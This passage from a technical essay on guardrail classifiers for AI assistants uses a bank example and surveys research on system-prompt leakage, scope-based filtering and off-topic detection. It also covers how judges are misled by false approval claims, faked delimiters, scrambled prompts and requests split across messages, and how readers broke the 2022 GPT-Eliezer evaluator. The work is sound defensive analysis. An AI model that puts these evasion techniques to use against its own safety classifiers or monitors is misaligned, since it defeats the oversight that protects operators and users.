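These limits apply to an attacker who fools the model, but one who exploits a bug in the software that runs the model may gain whatever rights that software has. Withholding the system prompt doesn't restrict those rights, so the bank should also run the classifier's software without stored passwords or unnecessary network access.

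### Secrets in the main model

The main model still has the system prompt and can disclose it. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) obtained a secret from the system prompts of 296 out of 363 models, although many of the newest flagship models did not reveal it. Non-interference does not prevent this, because it concerns what reaches the classifier. Goguen and Meseguer also excluded cases in which someone works out a secret from information they are allowed to have. For example, a customer could work out the £30 limit without any attack by asking friends which fees the bank refunded.

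An isolated classifier can still reduce the number of extraction attempts that reach the main model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector built for this purpose. It has access only to the user's messages, not to the system prompt or the main model's replies. A small encoder first scores each message for signs of extraction. If a message passes, AdvGuard links it to the most similar earlier message in the session, provided the two are similar enough. A second network then classifies the resulting clusters. The clustering is meant to catch attackers who spread an extraction attempt over many messages that look harmless individually.

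In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary messages, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the mix, and flagged at most 3.4% of harmless messages. At that highest rate, the bank, which receives 10,000 messages a day, would block about 340 harmless customer messages daily. When Nayan and colleagues placed AdvGuard in front of models attacked by automated tools that adapt to each reply, the attackers recovered an exact copy of the system prompt in at most 1% of cases.

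Nayan and colleagues call these results empirical and do not claim formal confidentiality. AdvGuard receives neither the system prompt nor the replies, so it can detect behaviour that looks like extraction but cannot determine whether anything has leaked. Its memory of the session also weakens two of the protections described above, because messages that quote earlier replies stay in its records and an attacker's earlier messages can affect how it classifies later ones.

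### Filters that must know the secret

An output filter that detects leaks of a secret can't be isolated from that secret. To find out whether a reply contains GW-417, for example, the filter has to compare the reply with GW-417. Purdue's slides describe the same difficulty with passwords. A password checker's answer has to depend on the password, so the checker cannot satisfy non-interference, and designers need a separate rule for which facts about the password it may release.

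Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, accept this and try to control what the filter's decisions reveal. They note that a system prompt is perfectly private only if the developer never gives it to the model, which would make it useless. PromptKeeper instead checks each reply for dependence on the prompt:

1. Before the service opens, the developer generates many replies with the system prompt and many without it.
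2. For each reply, the software calculates the average log-probability that the model gives to its words when the system prompt is in the context.
3. When a user sends a message, the software makes the same calculation for the new reply and tests which of the two groups it resembles more.
4. If the reply seems to leak the prompt, the model writes a new one using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions.

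A refusal in the last step would leak information. If a user gets the model to repeat a guess about the system prompt, and the filter refuses only when the guess is right, the refusal confirms the guess. With a dummy prompt, the user gets an ordinary-looking reply either way. However, the new reply ignores the developer's instructions. If the filter wrongly flagged the bank's answer on card fees, the customer would get a general chatbot's answer that doesn't take the bank's rules into account. Jiang and colleagues had to test their method on two fairly small open models because commercial services do not provide the probabilities it needs.

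The filter can be ordinary code instead of a language model. Code can search a reply for "GW-417", and no wording in the reply can make it ignore a match or print that string. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which teams tried to protect a secret in a system prompt. One of the three winning teams used code that detected the secret even with small changes, such as different capitals or missing characters. The team also put decoy secrets in the prompt, and the code removed these too, so a match did not show which string was real. Competition rules in *Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems* (2024) let defenders give the secret to a language model that filters the output. But the winning team used its language model only to restore capital letters, because the model made unwanted edits when given more complex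 instructions.

Deterministic matching works well for the refund code but poorly for the refund rule. The code is one fixed string, so the filter can catch it unless the main model spells it out in words or puts it in some other form. The rule has no fixed wording, and a reply such as "we don't ask for proof on small amounts" discloses much of it without repeating a phrase from the system prompt. To recognise every paraphrase, the filter would have to be a language model with the rule in its context, and an attacker could then try to mislead it through text in the reply.

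The bank can avoid the conflict for the code, because the main model does not need GW-417 to decide on a refund. The model can output the amount and the customer's account, and an ordinary program can add GW-417 before sending the request to the payment system. OpenSSH protects its private key in much the same way. The rule has to stay in the system prompt because the main model uses it. The bank should therefore expect some customers to discover the rule, and could set a yearly limit on refunds in the payment system so that a leak costs little.

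### The two designs compared

The table assumes that the policy contains no part of the system prompt and that the application has no accidental route between them.

| Attack | Isolated classifier | Shared-context classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the refund code from a written explanation | Prevented, apart from lucky guesses | Possible in one message |
| Recovering the code or rule from a series of verdicts | Prevented, however many messages the attacker sends | Possible, at up to one bit per "allow" or "block" |
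| Telling the classifier to be lenient through a hostile system prompt | Prevented, unless developers can edit the policy | Possible |
| Taking over the classifier completely | Attacker controls the verdict and any explanation | Attacker also gains access to the system prompt |
| Misleading the classifier with user text | Possible | Possible |
| Probing the classifier policy | Possible | Possible |
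| Getting the main model to disclose the system prompt | Possible after an "allow" | Possible after an "allow" |

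## What the classifier misjudges without the system prompt

An isolated classifier gives a message the same verdict in every application that uses it with the same policy. This keeps the system prompt out of reach, but it also causes mistakes, because whether a message is acceptable often depends on what the application is for:

| Message | Proper in | Forbidden in |
|---|---|---|
| "Send £400 to Maria Lopez." | A banking assistant that makes payments | A travel assistant |
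| "Write a Python script that sorts these dates." | A coding assistant | A chatbot about healthcare policy |
| "Write a letter from a bank that asks a customer for her passcode." | A training tool for fraud investigators | A bank's customer assistant |

### One message, two correct verdicts

Suppose a platform puts one isolated classifier, with one policy $p$, in front of all these applications. Let $y(u,s)$ be the correct verdict on the message $u$ in the application with system prompt $s$. For the payment request, $y$ is "allow" with the banking assistant's prompt and "block" with the travel assistant's. The classifier computes $g(u,p)$, which gives the same verdict in both applications, so it must be wrong in one of them, even with a larger model or more training data.

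The size of the problem depends on how often such messages turn up. Let $P(u)$ be the share of all messages that are $u$, and let $q(u)$ be the fraction of those that arrive in applications where $u$ is proper. The lowest error rate that any classifier of this kind can reach is

$$E_{\min} = \sum_u P(u)\,\min\big(q(u),\,1-q(u)\big)$$

If 70% of requests to send money go to assistants that make payments, the best the classifier can do is allow them all, and it will be wrong about the other 30%. The error is small if $q(u)$ is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every message. Requests for help with a bombing, for example, cause little error because hardly any application should answer them.

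This limit applies only if every application uses the same policy. A bank that writes its own policy can describe the assistant's purpose in it and still leave out the refund rule and the code GW-417. The practical question is therefore how much useful information about the application a developer can put in the policy without including anything secret.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If the classifier wrongly blocks a message, the customer gets a stock reply and the main model cannot correct the mistake. If it wrongly allows a harmless but off-topic request, the main model still has the system prompt and may decline. A developer whose classifier serves many applications therefore has good reason to allow ambiguous messages and block only those that would be unacceptable in almost any application. Meta made much the same choice when it limited Prompt Guard 2 to explicit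 jailbreak techniques.

### Off-topic detection in 2024

The most direct remedy is to give the classifier the system prompt and have it check whether the message fits. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) built an early detector of this kind in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*. They call a message off-topic if it is irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt.

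A developer who has not yet launched an application has no real user messages to train a classifier on, so Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o generate synthetic ones. It produced over 2 million pairs of system prompt and user message, and in half of them the message was off-topic. The set included very short messages and messages in several languages. The experiments used only a small part of these pairs, with 17,201 in the main test.

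Chua and colleagues trained two small models. The cross-encoder joins the system prompt and the message into one sequence and processes them together. The bi-encoder, with 33 million parameters, first converts each text into numbers separately, and further trained layers then compare the results. The test also included several simpler methods:

| Method | Off-topic messages caught | Flagged messages that really were off-topic |
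|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge, with no extra training | 99% | 95% |
| No classifier: GPT-4o as main model, with instructions to refuse off-topic requests | 97% | 94% |
| The cross-encoder before training on this task | 93% | 53% |
| ColBERT, a model for text search | 73% | 72% |
| Comparison with six example messages | 63% | 94% |
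| Similarity score between the two texts | 42% | 97% |

The fourth row matters most for isolated classifiers. With the system prompt in its context and no classifier in front of it, GPT-4o refused nearly all the off-topic messages. When ordinary users wander off topic, it may therefore matter very little to the operator that an isolated classifier cannot see the system prompt. The main model's refusals would probably be less reliable against people who deliberately try to redirect it.

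These scores are probably higher than a developer would see in practice, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and test messages. On 29,635 pairs that Llama 3.1 wrote, the share of off-topic messages caught fell to 94% for the cross-encoder and 90% for the bi-encoder. The study also did not test a classifier that was given no information about the application, so it shows that a small classifier can use a system prompt well but not how much worse it would do without one.

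Chua and colleagues also claim that their detectors generalise to harmful requests. They paired requests from existing collections with randomly chosen system prompts, and the bi-encoder flagged 99% of HarmBench's harmful requests. This is weak evidence that the bi-encoder recognises harm, since almost any message is off-topic for a random system prompt.

The paper acknowledges that the method suits applications with a well-defined purpose, because hardly anything is off-topic for a general-purpose assistant. The method also gives up isolation from the system prompt, since its verdicts can depend on any part of that prompt.

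### A list of allowed tasks

A developer can instead write down what the application is for and give the classifier only that. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Uber runs in front of its customer-facing agents. The classifier receives the user's message and a plain-language list of the requests that the particular agent may handle, then outputs "allow" or "block". A second check applies a similar list to the agent's replies.

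To build the list, Uber's developers first have a language model read the agent's program, tools and system prompt and list the requests the agent supports. The guardrail then runs on live traffic without blocking anything, and the developers add legitimate requests that the model missed. A person reviews every version before it takes effect.

To test the idea, Pal and colleagues made a benchmark called PAGE, with 2,180 messages for four simulated agents that handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. In 288 cases they took a request that was valid for one agent and gave it to another, which is the payment example above on a larger scale. They then varied what the classifier received:

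| Information about the agent | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| A list of allowed tasks | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden requests | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

Attacks look much the same in every application, so the classifier caught most of them with only a general description of the agent. It needed a list of the agent's allowed tasks to recognise competent, polite requests meant for some other agent. A list of forbidden requests helped little, because nobody can list everything an agent is not for. Adding it to the list of allowed tasks helped the classifier catch a few more bad messages but more than doubled the false positive rate. A bank with 10,000 messages a day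 would go from blocking about 360 harmless ones to about 820.

There are several reasons to discount these figures. Pal and colleagues labelled the messages using the same lists of allowed tasks that they gave the classifier, which favours those lists. The results pool users' messages with agents' replies, so they don't measure an input classifier alone. Even the weakest setup included a description of the agent, so a fully isolated classifier with a general policy would presumably catch fewer than 57.3% of the out-of-scope messages, but the study does not measure this.

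The gain from revising the list appears to be real. In a separate test, Pal and colleagues split PAGE into three parts and tried each version on a part they had not used to write it. With successive versions, the guardrail blocked 81.2%, 93.9% and then 95.8% of out-of-scope messages. They report that in production it blocks under 1% of legitimate messages and lets through under 2% of those it should block.

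A list helps only if the classifier is capable enough to apply it. In Uber's trials on one of its agents, a model with 3 billion parameters approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. The model Uber chose has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, and it approved 99% to 100%. But it also let through 15% of a set of general attacks, more than any of the other models.

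Messages that combine a proper request with an improper one are also difficult, and the classifier blocked 92.2% of them. Blocking is right when a customer asks about a card fee and also tells the model to export other people's account data, but if she instead adds a request for a pancake recipe, blocking the message leaves her fee question unanswered too.

### The model's response as context

More context can also reduce false alarms about messages that only look dangerous. In their survey of jailbreak guardrails, Wang and colleagues tested detectors on 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, both with the input alone and with the main model's response included. WildGuard, an open moderation model, wrongly flagged more than 10% of the prompts from the input alone and fewer than 5% when it also had the response. Llama Guard and GuardReasoner, another detector, showed the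 same pattern.

WildGuard's lower false positive rate came with only a small loss of security. Across nine kinds of jailbreak, attacks on a Llama 3 model succeeded an average of 14.3% of the time when WildGuard checked only the input, 15.8% when it checked both, and 23.7% without any guardrail.

This is only indirect evidence about system prompts, because the extra context was the response. A response shows directly whether the main model is producing anything harmful, which the classifier would otherwise have to guess, while a system prompt describes only the setting. A classifier that judges a response together with its input, called an exchange classifier, also has to wait for the main model to start writing, and the main model writes with the system prompt in its context.

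### When extra text makes verdicts worse

Giving a classifier more text can also do harm. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The study retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each of 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks. Five guardrail models then classified every request twice, once alone and once with the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's open models, prompted to act as classifiers.

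The passages were harmless and had no bearing on whether the request was acceptable, so a reliable classifier would have given the same verdict both times. She and colleagues measured how often it did not:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of requests whose verdict changed}}{\text{total number of requests}}$$

On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from about 3% to 24% across models. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, and about 90% of its changes were for the worse.

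She et al. ran a similar test on 54,179 responses from eight language models. Adding the passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts. The responses had no labels giving the correct verdict, so they checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and judged that 64% had gone from right to wrong.

Adding one passage caused most of the damage, and adding more did little further harm. Randomly chosen passages also caused many changes, so the problem was not limited to relevant text.

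The result was different when she and her colleagues repeated the input test with 1,569 requests that look harmful but are not. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but only a third of these changes were for the worse, and the overall false positive rate fell. They attribute this to calm, informative passages pushing the classifier towards "safe", which corrects some false alarms but also makes it miss some harmful requests. If that is right, the context made the classifier more lenient rather than helping it interpret the request.

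Neither remedy tested helped much. Having the larger OpenAI model reason for longer cut its flip rate on inputs by about half a percentage point. Telling the models to ignore the retrieved documents led three of the five input classifiers to change fewer verdicts, but for four of the five, a larger share of the changes were for the worse.

This evidence is consistent with the results from PAGE. Wikipedia passages are irrelevant to the verdict by design, while a list of an agent's tasks is information the classifier needs. A real system prompt contains both kinds of text. The bank's prompt defines what the assistant may do, but it also contains instructions about politeness and perhaps pages of opening hours and product names. None of these studies tested whether such material makes a classifier more lenient, but it might well, as the passages did. If so, a short description of scope would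 be better than the full system prompt for accuracy as well as for secrecy.

### How much to tell the classifier

Let $a$ be whatever description of the application the developer gives the classifier as part of its policy. If the verdict can depend on the system prompt only through $a$, then

$$I(C;S \mid U) \leq H(a)$$

An attacker can therefore learn no more about the system prompt from the verdicts than $a$ contains, however many messages they send. If $a$ contains nothing secret, even an attacker who takes complete control of the classifier learns nothing secret. Developers can supply this information in four main ways.

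The developer picks an **application label**, such as "retail banking", from a fixed list. With 32 labels, $a$ has at most five bits, and any customer of the bank already knows the label. It would let the classifier block a request for a Python script, but it doesn't specify what this particular assistant can do. If the bank's assistant answers questions about cards but can't make payments, a request to send £400 to Maria Lopez still looks like ordinary banking. In the PAGE test, the classifier missed over 40% of out-of-scope messages even with general descriptions, which contained at least as much information as a label.

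The bank could write a scope stating that the assistant answers questions about accounts and cards, handles disputed card fees and does not make payments. A customer could learn all of this by using the assistant, so the scope reveals no secrets.

Newer classifiers can apply such rules without retraining. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the American bank Capital One. It takes a message and a list of written rules, and returns "compliance" or "violation" for each rule. The developers tested it on rules from 20 categories kept out of its training. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flagged messages that were violations, was 86.6% when it answered directly and 88.2% when it could choose which rules to reason about before answering. WildGuard, which has a fixed list of harms, scored 77.5%.

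Gemma 4, a general model with 26 billion parameters and no guardrail training, scored 88.8%, slightly better than AdaGuard. A bank could probably start with a written scope and a general model, without training anything. Speed might be a problem, since Gemma took 3.9 seconds per message and AdaGuard took 2.6 seconds even without reasoning.

**A list of allowed tasks.** A list like Uber's is more precise than a general statement of scope, and it can be fast. Uber's classifier outputs a single token, and about 93% of its input is the same for every request, so the server can process that part once and reuse the result. The median time for a call to the model was about 25 milliseconds or less. (Capital One used different hardware and had its model write much longer output, so the two times are not directly comparable.)

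The list reveals what the agent can do, possibly including features the company has not announced. It also helps an attacker somewhat. Pal and colleagues had several advanced language models attack the guardrail with different amounts of knowledge, and having the exact list helped them most. Even then, the guardrail blocked over 85% of the attacks from the most capable model, compared with over 90% in all other cases. The attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first-round attacks, so a determined person might do better.

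If the bank lets its assistant order replacement cards but forgets to update the list of allowed tasks, the classifier will block every customer who asks for one. A model that drafts the list from the system prompt could also copy a secret into it, for example by listing "refund one card fee of up to £30 without evidence". The person who reviews the list therefore has to check it for secrets as well as accuracy.

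The developer can train a separate classifier for each application, using examples of messages that the application should accept or reject. The scope is then encoded in the classifier's weights, so the application needs to send it only the message. Uber also tried this, and its trained classifiers worked well for the agents in their training data but did worse on new agents or when an agent's scope changed. Each change required more training.

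What such a classifier contains is also harder to check than a one-page scope, because nobody can easily find something like the refund rule in a model's weights. If the bank trained the classifier on past refund requests labelled according to the £30 limit, it could learn the limit, and its verdicts could reveal it.

For most applications, giving the classifier a written scope or a list of tasks seems best. Either one contains most of the useful information in the system prompt, and a person can check it for secrets. But neither helps the classifier judge messages that are improper only because of a secret in the system prompt, such as a question about the largest fee the bank will refund without evidence.

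The bank could add a line to the policy that forbids questions about refunds without evidence, but anyone who obtained the policy could then guess the rule. A vaguer line against questions about internal limits would reveal less, but it might also block a customer who only wants to know her overdraft limit.

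## Input text that misleads the classifier itself

An isolated classifier's verdict $c = g(u, p)$ does not depend on the system prompt, but it must depend on the user's text $u$, where an attacker can write anything. Suppose a user asks a bank's assistant for help with a fraudulent letter and adds a line, meant for the classifier, claiming that the bank's staff have already approved the request. Keeping the system prompt away from the classifier does nothing to stop that line from misleading it.

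A general model that serves as a judge is especially exposed, because the application joins the policy and the message into one sequence. The judge $J$ computes

$$c = J(p \,\|\, u)$$

which has the same form as the main model's $F(s \,\|\, u)$. The bank added a classifier because it did not trust the main model with hostile text, and the judge has to process the same text in the same way. A false "allow" is often all the attacker wants.

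Willison (2022) raised this objection in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, a few months before the dual LLM pattern. People had proposed screening user text with a second model, and he cited a message by Marco Bueno that addressed the main model and the detector in turn. Willison thinks a filter that works 99% of the time is no good for security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. A developer who patches a weakness with another model also can't be sure that the patch works. He accepts that 95% may be enough for some applications, for instance when a malicious user would only get a strange answer in private, but it would not be enough for a bank assistant that can send refunds.

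### The prompt evaluator of 2022

In December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman (2022) of Aligned AI proposed in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* that a separate language model evaluate each prompt before ChatGPT received it. Users were already getting around ChatGPT's safeguards, mostly by asking for forbidden things indirectly, such as through a story. In their tests, Armstrong and Gorman used ChatGPT as the evaluator too.

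The evaluator was an isolated classifier, since it received only its own policy and the user's text. The policy told it to act as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about dangerous AI, and said that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts. The user's prompt came next, followed by a line stating that the prompt had ended and a question about whether to allow it. The evaluator had to answer yes or no and then explain why. If it answered yes, the prompt would go to ChatGPT; otherwise, the user would get an error message.

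The evaluator rejected a request for a poem about burglary, a request for tax fraud advice in a comic dialect, and several attempts to get ChatGPT to plan as a rogue AI. It accepted a question about the time in an Italian city. Armstrong and Gorman reported that the evaluator had eliminated jailbreaking in their tests so far, but they had done little testing. They put the probability that someone would break this exact approach in the first week at 95%, and the probability that variants of it would still be useful for AI systems short of superintelligence at 70%.

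Readers broke the evaluator and posted their results in the comments. Some wrote messages that the evaluator treated as part of its own instructions, and others made false claims about the evaluator's role. A "yes" from the evaluator did not always mean an attack had succeeded. When the researcher Beth Barnes posted an early attempt, Gorman replied that ChatGPT produced nothing dangerous in response to the same message, so the verdict seemed correct. Barnes then posted a message that passed the evaluator and led a language model to write something harmful. Another reader objected that she could not choose the topic of the harmful answer, and she posted a method for doing that too.

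The evaluator also rejected many harmless requests. It rejected all four that one reader tried, including one for birthday ideas for a ten-year-old. The policy's wording seems to have caused much of this. One reader thought the warning about hackers carried too much weight. Another, Julian Bradshaw, replaced Yudkowsky in the policy with an unnamed AI researcher and removed the request for an explanation. His version still rejected the malicious examples from the post and accepted the few harmless requests he tried.

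Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, pointed out a simpler flaw. A language model writes its output in order, so an evaluator that answers first and explains afterwards has chosen its verdict before doing any reasoning. Armstrong agreed to reverse the order.

### Marking off the user's text

A footnote in Armstrong and Gorman's post said that anyone who used the idea should first make sure the model cannot confuse the user's text with its instructions. After readers' attacks, they added a note suggesting that developers retrain the model to treat user text as a separate type of input. As a stopgap, the application could generate a random string for each message and put it before and after the user's text.

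An attacker who knows a fixed marker can write a fake one, but a random string prevents this. In the comments, Armstrong suggested using fifteen characters, which gives $26^{15}$ possible strings, or more than $10^{21}$, with capital letters alone. However, the string only marks where the message starts and stops. An attacker can still persuade the judge without faking the message's end, for example by claiming in the message that the bank has approved it.

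The comments contain a small, informal test of such markers. Bradshaw put a symbol at the start of every line of user text, and ChatGPT then rejected a message that had worked before. But another reader reworked her own message until it passed despite the symbols. Barnes doubted that random strings would keep working in long messages and suggested limiting the length of the user's text. A follow-up post, *using pict against pastagpt jailbreaking*, adopted the random string and also removed Yudkowsky's name because attackers could easily exploit it.

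The follow-up also suggested marking the boundary with a special token that no user can type. Ordinary code could remove the token from every message, so nobody could fake the boundary. The judge's training would still determine whether it treats the text inside the boundary only as material to classify, as with role markers in the main model. Delimiters add almost no overhead, so the bank should use them, but they will not stop an attacker who writes misleading text without faking the boundary.

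### Reasoning first, then voting

A later version of the evaluator did much better on harmless messages. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, had it reason first and end with "yes" if the prompt was dangerous or an attempted jailbreak, or "no" if it was neither. They ran it several times on each prompt, counted 2 points for each "yes" and −1 for each "no", and blocked the prompt if the total was positive. With $Y$ "yes" answers in $N$ runs, the rule is to block if

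$$2Y - (N - Y) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad Y > \tfrac{N}{3}$$

The classifier ran five times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where two "yes" answers were enough to block a prompt, and 25 times with the much smaller Llama 3 8B, where blocking required nine.

Voting reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a classifier runs five times independently and flags a message if at least two runs flag it. If a single run catches a certain attack 60% of the time, voting raises the rate to 91%. But if the attacker rewords the message so that a single run catches it only 5% of the time, voting lowers the rate to about 2%.

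The main tests used harmful requests with randomly scrambled letters and capitals, a known way to get past a model's safety training. Both evaluators blocked all 1,045 scrambled prompts that an earlier study had used successfully against leading models, and at least 99.5% of the prompts in every other scrambled set. Of 250 normal prompts, the Claude evaluator blocked none and the Llama evaluator blocked one. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for the Llama evaluator's false positive rate extends to 2.2%. At that rate, the bank would block about 220 harmless messages a day.

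Harmless prompts that look dangerous are harder to classify. For their survey, Wang and colleagues tested SelfDefend, another detector that prompts a language model. One of its two versions wrongly flagged 22.1% of these prompts.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that an attacker faces conflicting demands, because a prompt must be clear enough for the main model to answer but obscure enough to get past the evaluator. This argument works well for scrambled text but less well for the messages from 2022, which were readable and included reasons for the evaluator to answer yes. Nobody had designed the scrambled prompts to mislead an evaluator, so the high scores are weak evidence of how well the evaluator would handle prompts that were.

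### Attacks designed for detectors

Known-answer detection tries to detect injected instructions by checking whether a language model follows them. The application generates a random key, tells a detector model to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows, and then adds the untrusted text. If the detector does not return the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the application rejects the text. But the key has to be in the detector's input, and Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that an attacker who knows about the scheme can usually evade it.

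Judges built from general models have a similar problem. In *Same Model, Different Hat*, a report from the security company HiddenLayer, McCauley and Schulz (2025) found that such a judge can share the main model's weakness, so that one input misleads both.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues tested whether prompt injections could make guardrails built on language models abandon their safety check and output something unrelated. None of the 203 samples they used from a public dataset did so. However, the survey describes the guardrails' ability to recognise and filter these attacks as "modest at best".

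These results are compatible. The 203 samples came from a general collection, and probably few or none of them targeted a guardrail. An attacker also has no reason to make a guardrail output something unrelated, since a false "safe" is more useful and looks just like an ordinary verdict. Typed output doesn't prevent this, because a classifier limited to answering "allow" or "block" can still give the wrong answer.

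The low detection rates may also partly reflect the guardrails' policies. Wang and colleagues chose these guardrails to catch jailbreaks, and several of them look for harmful content. A message meant to give an assistant a new task but containing no harmful request could correctly count as safe under such a policy.

Armstrong and Gorman expected evaluators to improve as language models improved. One of their readers replied that anything smart enough to detect malicious intent is also complex enough for malicious intent to fool it. By 2025, evaluators had become far better at judging ordinary messages, as predicted, but messages designed to mislead them still could. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well be harder to mislead.

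### When both models fail on the same message

An attack has to get past both the classifier and the main model. If the classifier misses a share $m$ of attacks, the share that succeed is

$$P(\text{success}) = m \times P(\text{main model complies} \mid \text{classifier misses})$$

Suppose the classifier misses 5% of attacks, and the main model would comply with 20% of all attacks if it received them. If the failures are independent, the main model complies with 20% of the missed attacks, and the success rate is $0.05 \times 0.20 = 1\%$. If the same prompts defeat both models, the main model complies with every missed attack, and the success rate is 5%, the maximum possible because the classifier blocks the other 95%.

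The bank gets 20 attacks a day, so a 1% success rate means one successful attack every five days, and 5% means one every day. An attacker who kept sending different messages, each with the same chance of success, would need 69 tries for an even chance of getting one through at 1%, and 14 at 5%. An attacker who learned from each refusal would probably need fewer.

Results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough check of independence. They sent 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet to Llama 3 8B, which complied with 7.8% of them when it had no guardrail. The third column multiplies this figure by the share of prompts that each guardrail let through:

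| Guardrail | Prompts let through | Success rate if failures were independent | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 59.9% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard, input only | 56.3% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| SelfDefend, direct version | 26.7% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Gradient Cuff | 5.8% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| WildGuard, input only | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

GradSafe blocked 40% of the prompts but hardly reduced the number of successful attacks, so nearly all the prompts it blocked must have been ones that Llama 3 would have refused anyway. Gradient Cuff let through far fewer prompts, but attacks succeeded more than three times as often as they would have if it and the main model failed independently. Both methods rely on the main model's own internal signals or refusals, which may explain why they tend to fail on the same prompts as the main model. SelfDefend uses a separate model instance, and its attack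 success rate was almost exactly what would be expected if the two failed independently.

This pattern is only suggestive. The measured rates for Gradient Cuff and WildGuard are based on only 16 and 4 prompts, respectively, and GPT-4o judged which answers were harmful enough to count. Llama Guard's failures overlapped somewhat with Llama 3's, even though it is also a separate model.

The bank therefore shouldn't multiply a classifier's published miss rate by the main model's compliance rate. It should run the same attacks through both models, including some written to mislead both, and count how many succeed.

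### Classifiers that do not follow instructions

Encoders such as Prompt Guard are not trained to follow instructions, so an instruction to return "allow" has no special effect on them. It may even raise the attack score, because it resembles the attacks in the encoder's training data.

Encoders have other weaknesses. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the first Prompt Guard model caught all 1,000 jailbreak prompts from the internet, but it let through 94% of the prompts from an automated tool that rewrites a request until the main model complies. That tool succeeded on 17% of its requests with Prompt Guard in place and 13% without a guardrail. With only 100 requests, the increase is probably due to chance, but Prompt Guard gave no protection against this tool. Prompt Guard also let through nearly all of the attacks that spread a request over several messages.

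Fine-tuned models such as Llama Guard fall between encoders and general judges. They process the policy and message together, as a judge does, but they are trained almost entirely to write verdicts. That may be why none of Wang and colleagues' injection samples got a guardrail to write something unrelated.

For the bank, a small encoder in front of a prompted judge would make sense. The encoder would catch familiar attack phrases, including many aimed at the judge, and the judge would apply the bank's written policy to the remaining messages. An attacker would then need a message that both misclassify. Armstrong and Gorman suggested using a second evaluator to protect the first, but a second judge would add less protection than the encoder because it would have to process the same hostile text and would have much the same weakness.

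### A different base model

If the classifier and main model come from different developers, an attacker can no longer rely on a weakness particular to one model's training. How much this helps is unclear, because giving the same model a different task already makes a large difference. When Armstrong and colleagues had Llama 3 8B evaluate 1,000 scrambled prompts that had made it give harmful answers, it blocked 998 of them. A model can apparently recognise a request as dangerous when asked to classify it, even if it would have complied when asked to answer it.

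That result is evidence against the worst case in the arithmetic above, in which every prompt that defeats one model also defeats the other. It doesn't show that the failures are independent, because the prompts only had to defeat Llama 3 as a main model. The Claude evaluator blocked 999 of the same prompts, so changing the base model made almost no further difference.

Different models can also misclassify the same message simply because it is hard to classify. In another set of 1,590 scrambled prompts, the Claude and Llama evaluators each missed only one, and both missed the same one. If their errors had been unrelated, the chance of the two misses coinciding would have been about 1 in 1,590. The scrambling probably made that prompt hard for any model to recognise.

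Using a different base model for the classifier is still sensible where it adds little expense or work. It should help most against attacks tuned to one model, and least against a plausible lie, which could mislead almost any judge.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers collect messages that misled the classifier, label them as attacks and retrain the classifier on them. This fixes known weaknesses and probably makes closely related attacks harder too. But Choudhary and colleagues doubt that it would be enough to fix known-answer detection, because attackers can express the same instruction in an almost unlimited number of ways. The argument also applies to other classifiers. In Liu's tests, detectors worked best on text that resembled their training examples, so attackers will look for text that differs from those examples.

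Training on more attacks may also make a classifier block people who only want to discuss them. Willison gives the example of a translation service whose injection filter would stop it from translating his own article about prompt injection. Similarly, a customer of the bank might paste in a suspicious message that claims to come from the bank and ask whether it is genuine. The message might well contain urgent instructions and false claims of authority, and a classifier trained to block both could turn her away. The bank could add harmless messages like hers to the training data, much as HaloGuard's developers paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. An attacker could then try to disguise an attack as a suspicious message for the bank to check, so the bank would have to test for that too.

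## Requests that reveal their purpose only inside the main model

Suppose a school runs a homework helper that may explain maths but must not solve pupils' assigned problems. A pupil sends it the steps of an assigned problem in three separate messages, asking it to multiply 17 by 6, then subtract 30 from the result, then divide what is left by 8. Each message is ordinary arithmetic, so an isolated classifier that receives them one at a time should allow all three. The main model has the whole conversation, and by its third reply it has solved the problem.

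Unlike the messages in the previous section, the pupil's messages don't mislead the classifier with false claims. They get through because the main model has more to work with than the classifier. It may have the earlier turns, a longer context, more computing power and the beginning of its own reply.

### Requests split over several messages

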